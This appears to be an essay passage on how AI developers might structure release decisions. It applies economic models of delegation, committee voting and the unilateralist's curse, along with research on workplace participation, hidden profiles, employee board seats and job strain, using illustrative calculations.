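A chief executive who cannot check the safety tests herself has to rely on what the safety lead tells her. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares asking a better-informed subordinate for advice with letting the subordinate decide. He finds that delegating is better for the superior as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

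Suppose the chief executive's ideal delay before a release is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 days. Only the safety lead knows the ideal figure, and he always wants 10 days more. If he decides, the delay is always 10 days too long for her. If he only advises, she cannot trust an exact figure, because he would add 10 days to it, she would subtract them, and he would add more. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the delay should be short (under 30 days) or long. She then picks 15 or 65 days, the middle of each range, and misses her ideal delay by 14.5 days on average, so she does better by letting him decide.

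If he wanted 30 extra days, she could not believe even the rough answer. She would pick 50 days and miss by 25 on average, which is better for her than delegating and always being 30 days over. Uncertainty about what a new AI model can do is large, which favours delegation, but people who want to release it and people who want to wait may also disagree widely, which weighs against delegation. The calculation also measures outcomes by the chief executive's preferences. If she is too hasty from the public's point of view, the safety lead's extra 10 days may be an improvement.

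The advantage of delegating also depends on having many possible options. In some models where the only options are to accept or reject, a superior with no information of her own gets the same decision whether or not she delegates, because she follows the recommendation.

Dessein also found that a superior who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who gives up control entirely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds the opposite when the veto leads the subordinate to drop bad proposals before submitting them, provided such proposals are likely enough. This seems plausible for releases, since a product team that expects the security lead to refuse a weak plan may never submit it. A veto that nobody has used for a year may therefore still have had an effect.

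The need to persuade someone can also affect what an expert investigates. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with the final say learns what is best for himself, whereas some advisory relationships lead him to gather information that is equally useful to the decision-maker. A safety lead with full control might test only the dangers that worry him, but if he had to convince a chief executive, he would have more reason to test whether a narrower release would work.

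### How many reviewers must approve

Delegation and advice concern one superior and one subordinate, but a release usually passes through several hands. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how the structure of an organisation combines its members' mistakes. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with what they called a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which at least k of n members have to approve. If each member approves independently with probability p, the committee approves with probability

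Σ (n choose j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n.

Suppose a reviewer approves a safe release with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, that 10% of proposed releases are unsafe, and that blocking a safe release causes a loss of 1. The expected loss per proposal is then 0.1 times the share of unsafe releases approved times the loss from each, plus 0.9 times the share of safe releases blocked. All figures in the table are invented for illustration or calculated from invented figures.

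| Rule | Unsafe releases that pass | Safe releases that pass | Expected loss if an unsafe release costs 50 | Expected loss if it costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% | 1.09 | 10.09 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 81% | 0.37 | 2.17 |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 36% | 99% | 1.81 | 18.01 |
| Five reviewers, three must approve | 5.8% | 99.1% | 0.30 | 2.90 |
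| Five reviewers, four must approve | 0.7% | 91.9% | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Five reviewers, each with a veto | 0.03% | 59% | 0.37 | 0.38 |

If the harm from an unsafe release is set at 50, a simple majority of five does better than giving each of the five a veto, because the vetoes block 41% of safe releases. If the harm is 500, the majority's loss rises to 2.90 and the vetoes do far better. Requiring four approvals out of five does better than either rule when the harm is between about 13 and 461. A developer that considered only a majority vote and individual vetoes would therefore miss the best rule over most of the plausible range of harm.

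The example agrees with Sah and Stiglitz's general finding that a committee should require more approvals when more of the proposals before it are bad or when the bad ones do more damage. They also found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but by less than one for each member added.

Under these assumptions, a chain of five superiors who can each reject a proposal makes the same decisions as a committee of five with vetoes. The chain needs about 3.8 reviews per proposal instead of 5, because higher levels never see what a lower level has rejected, but it takes the longest because the reviews happen one after another. OpenAI's written procedure for a release resembles the single reviewer more than the chain, although good advice should lower that reviewer's error rate.

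### Reviewers who share the same evidence

The low figures for five vetoes depend on the reviewers making mistakes independently. Reviewers at an AI developer often read the same test report. If the testers failed to reveal what the model can do, all five reviewers may approve the model for the same reason.

Suppose the shared evidence misleads every reviewer in 10% of unsafe cases, reviewers err independently in the rest, and each still passes 20% of unsafe releases overall. Two reviewers with vetoes then pass 11.1% of unsafe releases, compared with 4% if all errors were independent. A majority of five passes 11.0% instead of 5.8%, and five reviewers with vetoes pass 10.0% instead of 0.03%. Adding reviewers cannot bring the figure below 10%. If an unsafe release causes a loss of 500, the expected loss with five vetoes rises from 0.38 to 5.37. Requiring four approvals out of five is then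 the better rule, with an expected loss of 5.10.

Two reviewers with entirely separate evidence would pass only 4% of unsafe releases, a smaller share than five reviewers with vetoes would pass if they shared a report. A developer that wants more protection should therefore probably pay for a second, independent set of tests before it adds a third reviewer for the first set.

Shared errors can also make unanimous approval a weaker sign of safety than a split vote. In this example, a release that all five reviewers approved has about a 1 in 54 chance of being unsafe. If four approved and one opposed, the chance is about 1 in 4,800, because the objection shows that the evidence did not mislead everyone. The difference would be smaller if a flawed report misled most reviewers instead of all of them.

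*When Consensus Acquits* makes a similar argument about courts whose judges may have lost their independence. If such judges all vote to convict, their agreement may reflect whatever influenced them. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted defendants when its judges were unanimous for conviction. When reviewers unanimously approve a release, a developer could check whether they all relied on the same test, rather than automatically refusing the release.

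### When one person can act alone

In the table, the rule that lets either of two reviewers approve a release does worst, passing 36% of unsafe releases. If any one of five reviewers could approve, the figure would be 67%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action alone, the person who judges it most favourably decides for everyone, even if they all want only the common good.

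In their model, N people each estimate the true value V of an action and act if their estimate is positive. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is less than x. The chance that at least one person acts is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. Suppose the action is harmful (V = −1) and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person then acts about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%.

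The same problem arises when any one person can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues treat that case as formally equivalent, except that the most pessimistic estimate decides and the group acts too rarely. The five vetoes that block 41% of safe releases are an example. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to treat a right to release differently from a right to stop.

Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is more serious when an action is irreversible. Colleagues can usually lift a mistaken stop after a second look, but they cannot recall published weights. If a mistaken stop did a tenth as much harm as a permanent refusal, the loss from five people's mistaken stops in the example would fall from 0.37 to about 0.04, provided the second look still caught the unsafe releases. This supports letting one person pause a release while requiring several to approve it. The argument is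 weaker when the pause itself does damage, for instance by delaying a security fix.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in such situations share their information, vote, or follow an existing institution that decides for the group. People who cannot communicate can each demand a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, with a standard deviation of 1 for both the true values and the errors, the best threshold rises from 0 for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Their example of successful restraint is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety.

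A rule inside one company cannot remove the unilateralist's curse from the industry. If five developers could each release a similarly dangerous model, the public's exposure would depend on the most optimistic developer, however many people at the other four could veto their own company's release. National laws have the same limitation when developers work in several countries.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have kept silent if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be better remembered, and that strong pressure to conform may have made some extra independence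 useful. The curse is an argument against letting one employee of an AI developer release a model, but it gives little reason to discourage an employee from warning colleagues, since a warning leaves the decision with the group.

### Strategic votes, pressure and the cost of delay

Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers vote according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that this assumption can fail when a jury must be unanimous. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, and a juror who takes this into account may treat their votes as better evidence than her own doubts. Requiring unanimity can then make a jury more likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty.

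The five reviewers with vetoes face the same temptation. A reviewer whose own evidence looks bad knows that her refusal matters only if the other four approve. Given four honest approvals and her own doubt, the release is still 461 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. If the loss from an unsafe release is 50, she does better to approve, and if her colleagues think the same way, their approvals carry little information. If the loss is 500, she should refuse. Refusing becomes the better choice at the same loss at which five vetoes become the best rule, because both depend on whether one doubt should outweigh four approvals.

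Sah and Stiglitz examined strategic voting and found that honest voting was stable for error rates like those in the example. But they compared voting with one's evidence only to voting against it, and did not consider voting to approve everything.

Juries may behave better when jurors can talk as well as vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the analysis and finds conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity works better than any other voting rule. In a release decision, the equivalent of a mistrial would be a third option besides approval and refusal, such as another round of tests.

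People may also use discussion to push their own interests. Dessein (2007), in *Why a Group Needs a Leader*, found that an open discussion followed by one leader's decision reduces such lobbying and often leads to better decisions than a majority vote. This is a reasonable argument for giving a chief executive the final word, but it requires that people can speak up. Whether group members share what they know has to be tested in experiments.

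Pressure to agree can do more damage than a badly chosen voting rule. Suppose everyone knows that the chief executive wants the release, and half of the reviewers who would have objected give in. Each reviewer's probability of approving an unsafe release then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and five reviewers with vetoes pass 7.8% of unsafe releases instead of 0.03%. Two reviewers with vetoes who didn't give in to pressure would pass 4%. A developer that gives reviewers vetoes but punishes them for using them could be less safe than one with fewer vetoes and better protection for objectors.

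No one at a developer knows the reviewers' error rates either. Unsafe releases are rare, and their harm may appear late or never, so there are few cases from which to estimate the rates. If reviewers approved 40% of unsafe releases instead of 20%, a majority of five would let through 32%, and giving each of the five a veto would be the best rule in the table even at a cost of 50. The error rate may also change with the number of reviewers. Aghion and Tirole show that when several superiors share the benefit of an investigation, each may do less of it in the hope that another will. The table's error rates would not apply to five reviewers who each skimmed the report for this reason.

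The developer's loss from delay also varies, and is larger when a competitor is about to release a similar product. If blocking a safe release caused a loss of 10 instead of 1, and an unsafe release still caused a loss of 50, a simple majority would become the best of the rules in the table. Urgency makes a refusal look more damaging and also weakens the review by encouraging rubber-stamping.

Much of the harm from an unsafe release may also fall on people outside the company. Suppose the loss is 500 for society but only 10 for the company. Of the rules in the table, the company would then choose a majority of five, which lets through 5.8% of unsafe releases. Society's expected loss would be 2.90, compared with 0.38 under five vetoes. The company's choice would be correct given its own losses, so better-informed reviewers or more honest votes would not change it. Making the company liable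 for the harm or giving a regulator a veto might.

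## Experiments and meta-analyses on participation and performance

Participation could improve a decision by making people work harder for a plan they helped to make, or by bringing in facts that the final decision-maker lacks. Most field experiments have measured output in factories and offices, where effort matters a lot. A developer deciding whether to release a model depends more on facts than on effort, and the best evidence on how groups share facts comes from laboratory experiments.

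### The Harwood pyjama factory

The best-known experiment took place in 1947 at the Harwood company's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. The factory paid by the piece, and whenever managers changed workers' tasks, output fell and some workers quit. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and the psychologist John French tested whether participation would help, and published the results in *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948).

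*Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) reconstructs what happened. Managers changed the jobs and piece rates of several groups. They told 18 pressers that competition made the change necessary and let them ask questions. A group of 13 folders chose representatives, who helped to design the new job and set its rate. In two smaller groups of folders, of eight and seven people, every member took part directly.

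The pressers' output fell by about 20% and did not recover, and three of the 18 quit within 40 days. The folders with representatives regained their old output in about two weeks, and the groups in which everyone took part ended up about 15% above their old output. Managers broke up the pressers' group after 32 days. Two and a half months later, they brought 13 of the pressers back together for another new job and let all of them take part. The group quickly reached the target.

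The second trial with the pressers is more convincing than the comparison between groups, because mostly the same people did badly without participation and well with it. The pressers were a poor control group for the folders. They did different work, and Kurt Lewin, the psychologist who had overseen the earlier research at the factory, had already described how they held production to 50 units a day and turned on a member who produced more.

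The groups also heard different reasons for the change. Managers showed the folders two similar garments and said that the one from 1947 had sold for half the price of the one from 1946. The folders therefore got a more vivid explanation along with more participation, and either could have raised their output. Desmond and Wilson point out that consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947, so a union official could have challenged the managers' claim. The factory's union had recently gained the right to negotiate piece rates, but William Gomberg, one of its senior officials, said the union had not known about the experiment. Alfred Marrow, who ran the company, thought that improbable but confirmed that nobody had announced the research.

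*Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* (Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen, 2017) concludes that workers at Harwood helped to choose methods, but management and the researchers set the goal of greater efficiency.

Other researchers had trouble repeating Harwood's successes, and so did French. In an earlier experiment, Alexander Bavelas let some of the factory's most productive workers vote on their own target. They raised output from 75 units an hour to 87 and then to about 90, and sustained the increase for five months. Two groups that held discussions but did not vote improved only slightly. When French repeated Bavelas's work, he got "very different" results, which he attributed to the difficulty of learning democratic leadership. He may be right, but almost any failed replication could be explained that way.

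French, Israel and Ås (1960), in *An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory*, had groups of shoe workers take part in decisions and found no clear difference in output. Attitudes improved mainly among workers who thought it legitimate for them to take part. The result was probably weak partly because the decisions the workers shared had little effect on how much they produced. Desmond and Wilson note that later replications, including the Norwegian one, were done with the unions' knowledge but received much less attention than the original experiment.

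### Clerks with more autonomy or more supervision

Morse and Reimer (1956), in *The Experimental Change of a Major Organizational Variable*, ran an experiment in four divisions that did the same kind of clerical work at an American insurance company. For a year, managers passed decisions down to the clerks in two divisions and up to more senior managers in the other two.

Productivity rose in all four divisions, by about 20% under greater autonomy and about 25% under greater hierarchy. Satisfaction rose among the clerks with more autonomy and fell among those with less. On these figures, a developer would choose hierarchy if it considered only output, and autonomy if it considered only staff satisfaction.

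The volume of paperwork was roughly fixed, so a division could raise productivity only by doing the same work with fewer people. Senior managers could order staff cuts more easily than a group of clerks could cut its own numbers. Rensis Likert, a social psychologist who championed participative management, argued that the hierarchical divisions were using up goodwill and would have fallen behind later. That is plausible given the drop in satisfaction, but a one-year experiment cannot confirm it.

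### Meetings in which supervisors listened

Wu and Paluck (2022), in *Having a voice in your group*, ran a much larger and better-controlled experiment at a Chinese clothing factory. It covered all 65 sewing groups, with 1,752 workers, nearly all women. Management valued strict hierarchy. At the usual morning meeting, supervisors lectured on working methods and announced each worker's goals.

Wu and Paluck randomly chose 31 groups and changed the format of one meeting a week for six weeks. In these meetings, a research assistant asked the workers to discuss their experience, methods and goals for 20 minutes while the supervisor kept quiet. In the other 34 groups, the supervisor ran the meeting as usual and an assistant conspicuously took notes, so that both sets of workers knew researchers were watching.

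Workers in the participatory groups earned 10.6% more over the six weeks, though the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 19%. Their pay depended entirely on output, so this measures productivity, and the result also held for the value of what they produced. They did not work longer hours. The gap was still 10.7% over the following six weeks, when no group held a participatory meeting. By the end of the study, 85% of these workers were still at the factory, compared with 77% of the others, and they reported greater job satisfaction and a greater sense of control.

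This is the strongest evidence that a small amount of participation can by itself raise output. Yet 55% of the American employees Wu and Paluck surveyed expected groups with high participation to be less productive, though most expected them to be happier.

The finding is less useful for safety decisions because the gain seems to have come from workers speaking up more often, which probably made them more motivated. Wu and Paluck found no sign that the workers had learned anything new from the meetings or set themselves new goals. The sewing workers were also paid for every extra garment, whereas a tester who finds a reason to delay a release may lose a bonus or annoy colleagues.

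Besides giving workers a say, the experiment kept the supervisor quiet and brought in an outsider to run the discussion. A company that only told its supervisors to consult workers more might get a smaller effect.

### Goals that staff help to set

Psychologists disagreed for years about whether letting people set their own goals, a common form of participation, improves performance. Gary Latham and his colleagues usually found that a goal assigned by a manager worked as well as a jointly set goal of equal difficulty. Miriam Erez and her colleagues found that people did much better when they had helped to set the goal.

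Part of the confusion came from goal difficulty. If people who help set their goals choose harder ones, they may perform better because the goals are harder, not because they took part. Both sides knew that a fair comparison needs to hold difficulty constant, but they still got different results.

Latham and Erez then designed a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke, a colleague both trusted, as mediator. *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (Latham, Erez and Locke, 1988) reports that their earlier results had differed mainly because of how the experimenter assigned the goal. In Latham's studies the experimenter gave a reason for the goal and expressed confidence that people could reach it, while in Erez's the experimenter stated the goal curtly. People who helped set the goal performed better than those given a curt instruction,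 but little or no better than those assigned a goal with a reason. Smaller differences in procedure also mattered, such as whether the instructions encouraged people to reject a goal they disliked.

The finding casts further doubt on the Harwood comparison, because the folders got both more participation and a fuller explanation. It also suggests that an AI developer's chief executive who sets a demanding safety standard and explains it well may win as much commitment from staff as one who negotiates it with them.

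But commitment to a standard is useful only if the standard is good. The experimenters controlled the goals to isolate motivation, so they could not test whether participants would have chosen better ones. In *Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Participation*, Latham, Winters and Locke (1994) found that people who helped work out a strategy for a complex task performed better than people who did not, partly because they found better strategies. Helping to set the goal made no significant difference. In safety testing, too, testers probably have more to add on how to find a dangerous ability than on how hard everyone should try to find it.

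### Facts that only one member knows

A group can outperform its best-informed member only if its members tell each other what they know. Psychologists test this with hidden profiles, which are problems where the facts every member knows favour one option but the full set of facts favours another.

Suppose three reviewers must choose whether to release a model to everyone or only to a few trusted customers. All three know the same two reasons for the wide release. There are three equally strong reasons for the narrow one, but each reviewer knows only one of these, and each knows a different one. Each reviewer therefore sees more reasons for the wide release, although the group as a whole knows more reasons for the narrow one. Giving every reviewer a veto would not help, because before they talk none of them has grounds to use it.

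In the original experiment, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split the same information among members to form a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did.

One reason is that more people can bring up a widely known fact. If each person who knows a fact has probability p of mentioning it, a fact known to n people comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.4, a fact that all three reviewers know has a 78% chance of coming up, compared with 40% for a fact that only one knows. Members also tend to enter a discussion with a preference and argue for it, so the shared facts get repeated, and a contrary fact that only one member knows may seem doubtful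 because nobody else can confirm it.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the problem. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought out a larger share of their members' unique facts made better decisions. It made no difference whether they talked face to face or through a computer.

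Hidden-profile experiments suggest that giving reviewers separate evidence may lose much of its advantage when they meet to discuss it. The usual remedies try to get reviewers to share what only they know. For example, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) found in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion* that groups discussed more of the facts that only one member held when everyone knew which member was the expert on what. A developer could name one reviewer as the expert on network attacks and another as the expert on the safeguards, and have each write down their evidence before the meeting.

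Disagreement also helps groups make better decisions. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) varied which candidate each group member favoured before the group met. Groups whose members disagreed found the best candidate more often than groups whose members agreed on a wrong one, even when no one had initially favoured the best candidate. A tester who opposes a release for a bad reason may therefore still improve the decision by making others look again at the evidence.

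A participative leader solves only part of the problem. *Leadership Style and the Discussion of Shared and Unshared Information in Decision-Making Groups* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz, 1998) compared leaders trained in a participative or a directive style. Groups under participative leaders brought out more facts. Directive leaders were more likely to repeat facts, especially those that only one member had known, which kept those facts in the discussion. But the group's decision could be better or worse depending on what the directive leader knew. This supports having a chair who first draws everyone out and then keeps bringing up the awkward facts.

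These laboratory groups mostly had nothing at stake and no history together. The experimenters gave them facts as short written statements and made sure a right answer existed. Reviewers of an AI model can ask for another test, which should help them. They may also have reasons to hide what they know, whereas most of the students simply failed to mention it.

### Average effects across many studies

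Meta-analyses of participation usually report correlations, where 0 means that participation and performance are unrelated and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. These correlations have generally been positive but small.

Miller and Monge (1986), in *Participation, Satisfaction, and Productivity*, found an average correlation of 0.34 between participation and satisfaction, and 0.15 between participation and productivity. Wagner (1994), in *Participation's Effects on Performance and Satisfaction*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that participation has reliable effects on both outcomes, but that the effects are small enough to raise doubts about their practical importance.

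Part of the apparent effect comes from how researchers collect data. Many use one questionnaire to ask employees both how much say they have and how well they perform. Someone who likes their job, or wants to seem consistent, may rate both highly. Wagner and Gooding (1987), whose results Wu and Paluck report, found an average correlation of 0.39 in studies that relied on self-reports alone and 0.12 in studies that used more than one method.

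The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that an employee or group with more participation than most also has a better outcome than most. The calculation assumes that both measures follow a bell curve. If participation and the outcome were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

| Relationship | Average correlation | Chance of an above-average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participation and satisfaction (Miller and Monge) | 0.34 | 61% |
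| Participation and productivity (Miller and Monge) | 0.15 | 55% |
| Participation and outcomes, self-reports only (Wagner and Gooding) | 0.39 | 63% |
| Participation and outcomes, several methods (Wagner and Gooding) | 0.12 | 54% |

The figure of 0.12 may be a little too low, since crude measures of output weaken any correlation, but most of the difference probably comes from measuring both variables with the same questionnaire. If an AI developer asked its staff in a single survey whether they have influence and whether the company handles safety well, it could easily find a strong correlation that would be weak evidence about the safety of its releases.

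An average can also hide differences between forms of participation. In *Employee Participation*, Cotton and colleagues (1988) sorted studies into six forms, including informal participation, short-term participation, employee ownership and representation. They concluded that the effects depended heavily on the form. Informal participation and ownership seemed to improve both performance and satisfaction, while short-term participation achieved little.

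Leana, Locke and Schweiger (1990) objected, in *Fact and Fiction in Analyzing Research on Participative Decision Making*, that the review had misclassified some studies and omitted others. The six forms also differ in several ways at once. A short-term scheme may also be formal, direct and limited to one topic, so its short duration may not be the cause of a poor result. Wagner's reanalysis, which used effect sizes, gave less support to sharp differences between the forms. In Wu and Paluck's study, the effect of six short meetings continued after the meetings ended, which is another reason not to dismiss brief schemes.

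Doucouliagos (1995), in *Worker Participation and Productivity*, combined 43 studies and found that participation in decisions was associated with higher productivity. Laws requiring codetermination, which gives employees a share in running the company, were associated with lower productivity. Such laws often apply only to firms above a certain size, which differ from smaller firms in many other ways, so the association is weak evidence that the laws reduced productivity.

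Newer meta-analyses examine shared leadership, in which team members influence and guide one another. *A Meta-Analysis of Shared Leadership and Team Effectiveness* (Wang, Waldman and Zhang, 2014) found a correlation of 0.34 with effectiveness, and a stronger relationship when the work was more complex. *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership–Team Performance Relations* (D'Innocenzo, Mathieu and Kukenberger, 2016) found a smaller correlation, which was weaker for complex tasks. Complexity is one of the main differences between judging an AI model and sewing, so this disagreement leaves a large gap in the evidence.

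### Hierarchy inside teams

*Why and When Hierarchy Impacts Team Effectiveness* (Greer and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies with 13,914 teams to examine how differences in power or status among members relate to team performance. Teams with more hierarchy tended to perform slightly worse, with an estimated correlation of −0.08. This is probably because hierarchy makes conflict more likely, particularly in teams whose membership keeps changing or whose members have different skills. The finding may apply to safety reviews, which often bring together people from different specialities.

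Greer and colleagues found no general support for the common argument that hierarchy benefits teams by helping them coordinate. Teams with complex or interdependent tasks did not gain more from hierarchy than other teams, but hierarchy did have more favourable effects when tasks were ambiguous. A release decision after inconclusive tests is highly ambiguous, so the small average effect of hierarchy is not a good reason to give nobody the final word on it.

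Staff can gain influence without managers losing it. If a safety team's findings lead the chief executive to impose stricter conditions on a release, the team has gained influence and the chief executive has arguably gained control over the product team. Tannenbaum found some evidence that organisations are more effective when people at every level exercise more control. This is an association, though, and effective organisations may find it easier to let everyone have a say.

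### Employees on company boards

The clearest evidence on employees' formal power at the top of a company comes from changes in the law. German stock corporations once had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. A reform exempted firms with fewer than 500 employees that incorporated after early August 1994. Slightly older firms of the same size had to keep their employee directors.

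Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) used this cut-off in *Labor in the Boardroom*. Firms founded shortly before and shortly after it should be similar apart from the rule, so later differences between them probably come from the employee directors. The researchers also made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the change did not affect, to rule out general trends.

They found that employee directors had no effect on wages or on the share of income that went to workers. Firms with employee directors invested at least as much as the others, and possibly more, although some economists had predicted that investors would hold back money if employees could demand more of the proceeds.

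Finland introduced employee representation in 1991 for firms with at least 150 employees. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compared how firms above and below that size changed after the law. Employees did not become less likely to quit, and job security, health and wages improved slightly at most. Productivity and firm survival rose a little. In interviews and surveys, people involved said that representation mainly helped information flow and did little to increase workers' power.

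Given these results, a few employee directors seem unlikely to cripple or transform an AI developer. Directors with a third of the seats cannot block anything if the other directors vote together, so the studies provide little evidence about boards on which staff hold half the votes or a veto. The studies also measured wages, investment and productivity, but not harm to the public.

The Finnish finding about information may be the most useful one for AI developers. An employee director could tell the other directors what managers had left out, for example that the testers had wanted two more weeks. On a committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, this information might matter more than the director's vote. That would depend on whether the testers trusted the director enough to speak up, and on whether the committee met before the release.

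### Software teams, research staff and rare failures

A few studies come closer to the work of an AI developer. UT News' *Giving Project Teams More Autonomy Boosts Productivity and Customer Satisfaction* (2022) describes an experiment at an Indian software company with 125,000 developers, where a central unit closely monitored projects. Senior directors gave certain teams more autonomy. Indranil Bardhan and Narayan Ramasubbu followed 461 projects over 50 months and compared teams with and without the added autonomy, before and after the change. Productivity and customer satisfaction improved with autonomy.

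The work is much closer to AI engineering than sewing is, and customers' opinions provide a check independent of the teams. But a customer can be happy with a model that helps someone else break into a hospital's network. Autonomy for product teams is also the kind most likely to speed up releases. If it frees them from the central unit that checks for danger, it could raise productivity while reducing safety.

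Research staff may respond to autonomy differently from development staff. *Autonomy, Gratification and R & D Outputs* compared 32 scientists who worked alone on projects with high or low autonomy. Those doing development work found it more gratifying and got on better with colleagues when they had high autonomy, but those doing research showed no such difference. With so few people spread over four conditions, the study could easily have missed a real effect, so it is weak evidence that AI researchers don't care about autonomy.

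Autonomy does not always help teams. Morgeson and colleagues (2006) list positive, mixed and negative results from earlier studies of semi-autonomous teams, and conclude that success must depend on other factors in the organisation. They also warn that a company takes a risk when it hands over control.

None of this research measured rare disasters, and an ordinary experiment could hardly do so. Suppose 2% of releases caused serious harm when managers decided alone, and participation cut the figure to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 releases under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. No developer makes that many major releases, and none would let researchers assign its safety procedures at random for long enough.

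A more practical experiment would test the steps that come before a disaster. Researchers could give review groups a test report with a hidden flaw and measure how many notice it. If participation raised that share from 50% to 70%, about 90 groups under each arrangement would be enough to detect the difference. The groups would still be judging an imaginary model, without pressure from a chief executive to release it soon.

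## Effects of participation on staff wellbeing

The meta-analyses found that people who take part in decisions tend to be more satisfied with their jobs, but a satisfied employee can still be exhausted or ill. Researchers who study strain and health have mostly asked whether having a say over their work protects people from the effects of heavy demands. They have largely studied civil servants, nurses and factory workers, who differ from AI developers' staff in pay, job security and the kinds of decisions they might influence.

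### Demands and job control

*Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (Karasek, 1979) proposed the demand-control model, the theory behind most of this work. In this model, heavy demands cause the most strain when workers have little control over their jobs. Suppose two testers each have a week to run ten days' worth of tests. One may drop the least informative tests or postpone the deadline, while the other has to finish everything on time. The model predicts more strain for the second tester.

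Researchers usually sort jobs into four types by demands and control, as Eriksson, Torén and colleagues (2021) do in *Psychosocial job exposure and risk of coronary artery calcification*. High-strain jobs combine high demands with low control, and low-strain jobs combine low demands with high control. Jobs are "active" if both are high and "passive" if both are low. Later versions of the model add support from colleagues and supervisors.

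Researchers disagree about how job demands and control combine to affect strain. Their effects may be separate, in which case more control helps people by about the same amount whatever their workload. Or control may act as a buffer, so that heavy demands do little harm to people who have enough control. A developer could keep a punishing release schedule with little harm to staff only if control is a buffer and staff have enough of it.

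### Whitehall II and other cohorts

The best-known evidence comes from Whitehall II, a study that has followed 10,308 British civil servants since the 1980s. *Low Job Control and Risk of Coronary Heart Disease in Whitehall II* (Bosma, Marmot and colleagues, 1997) reports results from two measurements of job control, taken about three years apart. Civil servants with low control both times had 1.93 times the odds of later coronary heart disease of those with high control both times (confidence interval 1.34 to 2.77). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for employment grade, and also appeared when personnel managers, rather than the civil servants themselves, rated the jobs. Job demands had no association with heart disease, so the results support only the part of Karasek's model about control.

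Job control rises with rank and income, so its effect on health is hard to separate from theirs. In *Contribution of Job Control and Other Risk Factors* (1997), Marmot and colleagues found that the odds of heart disease were 1.5 times as high for men in the lowest grade as for men in the highest. Adjusting for job control, height and standard risk factors such as smoking reduced the odds ratio to 0.95, and job control accounted for the largest part of the reduction. Low control may therefore be one reason junior staff get more heart disease. But it may also be a marker of low rank, and so of a poorer childhood, worse housing and less money, which grade does not fully capture.

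The pattern in Whitehall II did not hold for every disease. The review *Job strain and effort–reward imbalance as risk factors for type 2 diabetes* reports no clear association between job control and diabetes in analyses that adjusted for employment grade. The odds ratios were 0.77 for men and 0.82 for women, and both confidence intervals extended well to either side of 1.

Larger studies have found weaker associations with heart disease. *Chronic Occupational Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation*, a review, describes an analysis that pooled 13 European cohorts totaling 197,473 people. Those who reported job strain (high demands with low control) had a 23% higher risk over an average of 7.5 years, after adjustment for age and sex.

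Rugulies, Framke and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, followed 1.66 million Danish employees. They estimated each person's job strain from occupation, age and sex, so people who already felt unwell could not bias the result by describing their jobs as harder. Job strain was associated with a 16% higher risk of coronary heart disease before adjustment for household income and 10% after. Income accounted for more than a third of the excess risk, and the researchers caution that social position may still explain some of the rest. Even if strain caused all of the remaining 10%, it would add only about one case a year for every 7,000 employees.

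The Danish researchers also looked at people whose jobs changed. People who had just left high-strain jobs and people who had just entered them both had a 20% higher risk of heart disease than people who had stayed in jobs without strain. For people who remained in high-strain jobs, the risk was only 7% higher. This pattern makes it harder to argue that strain causes the disease, since leaving a high-strain job should then eventually lower the risk, even though one year may have been too short for any benefit to appear in a disease that develops over many years, and some people may have changed jobs because they were already ill. Estimating strain from occupation also hides the differences that matter most for participation, since two testers with the same job title would get much the same score even if only one had any influence.

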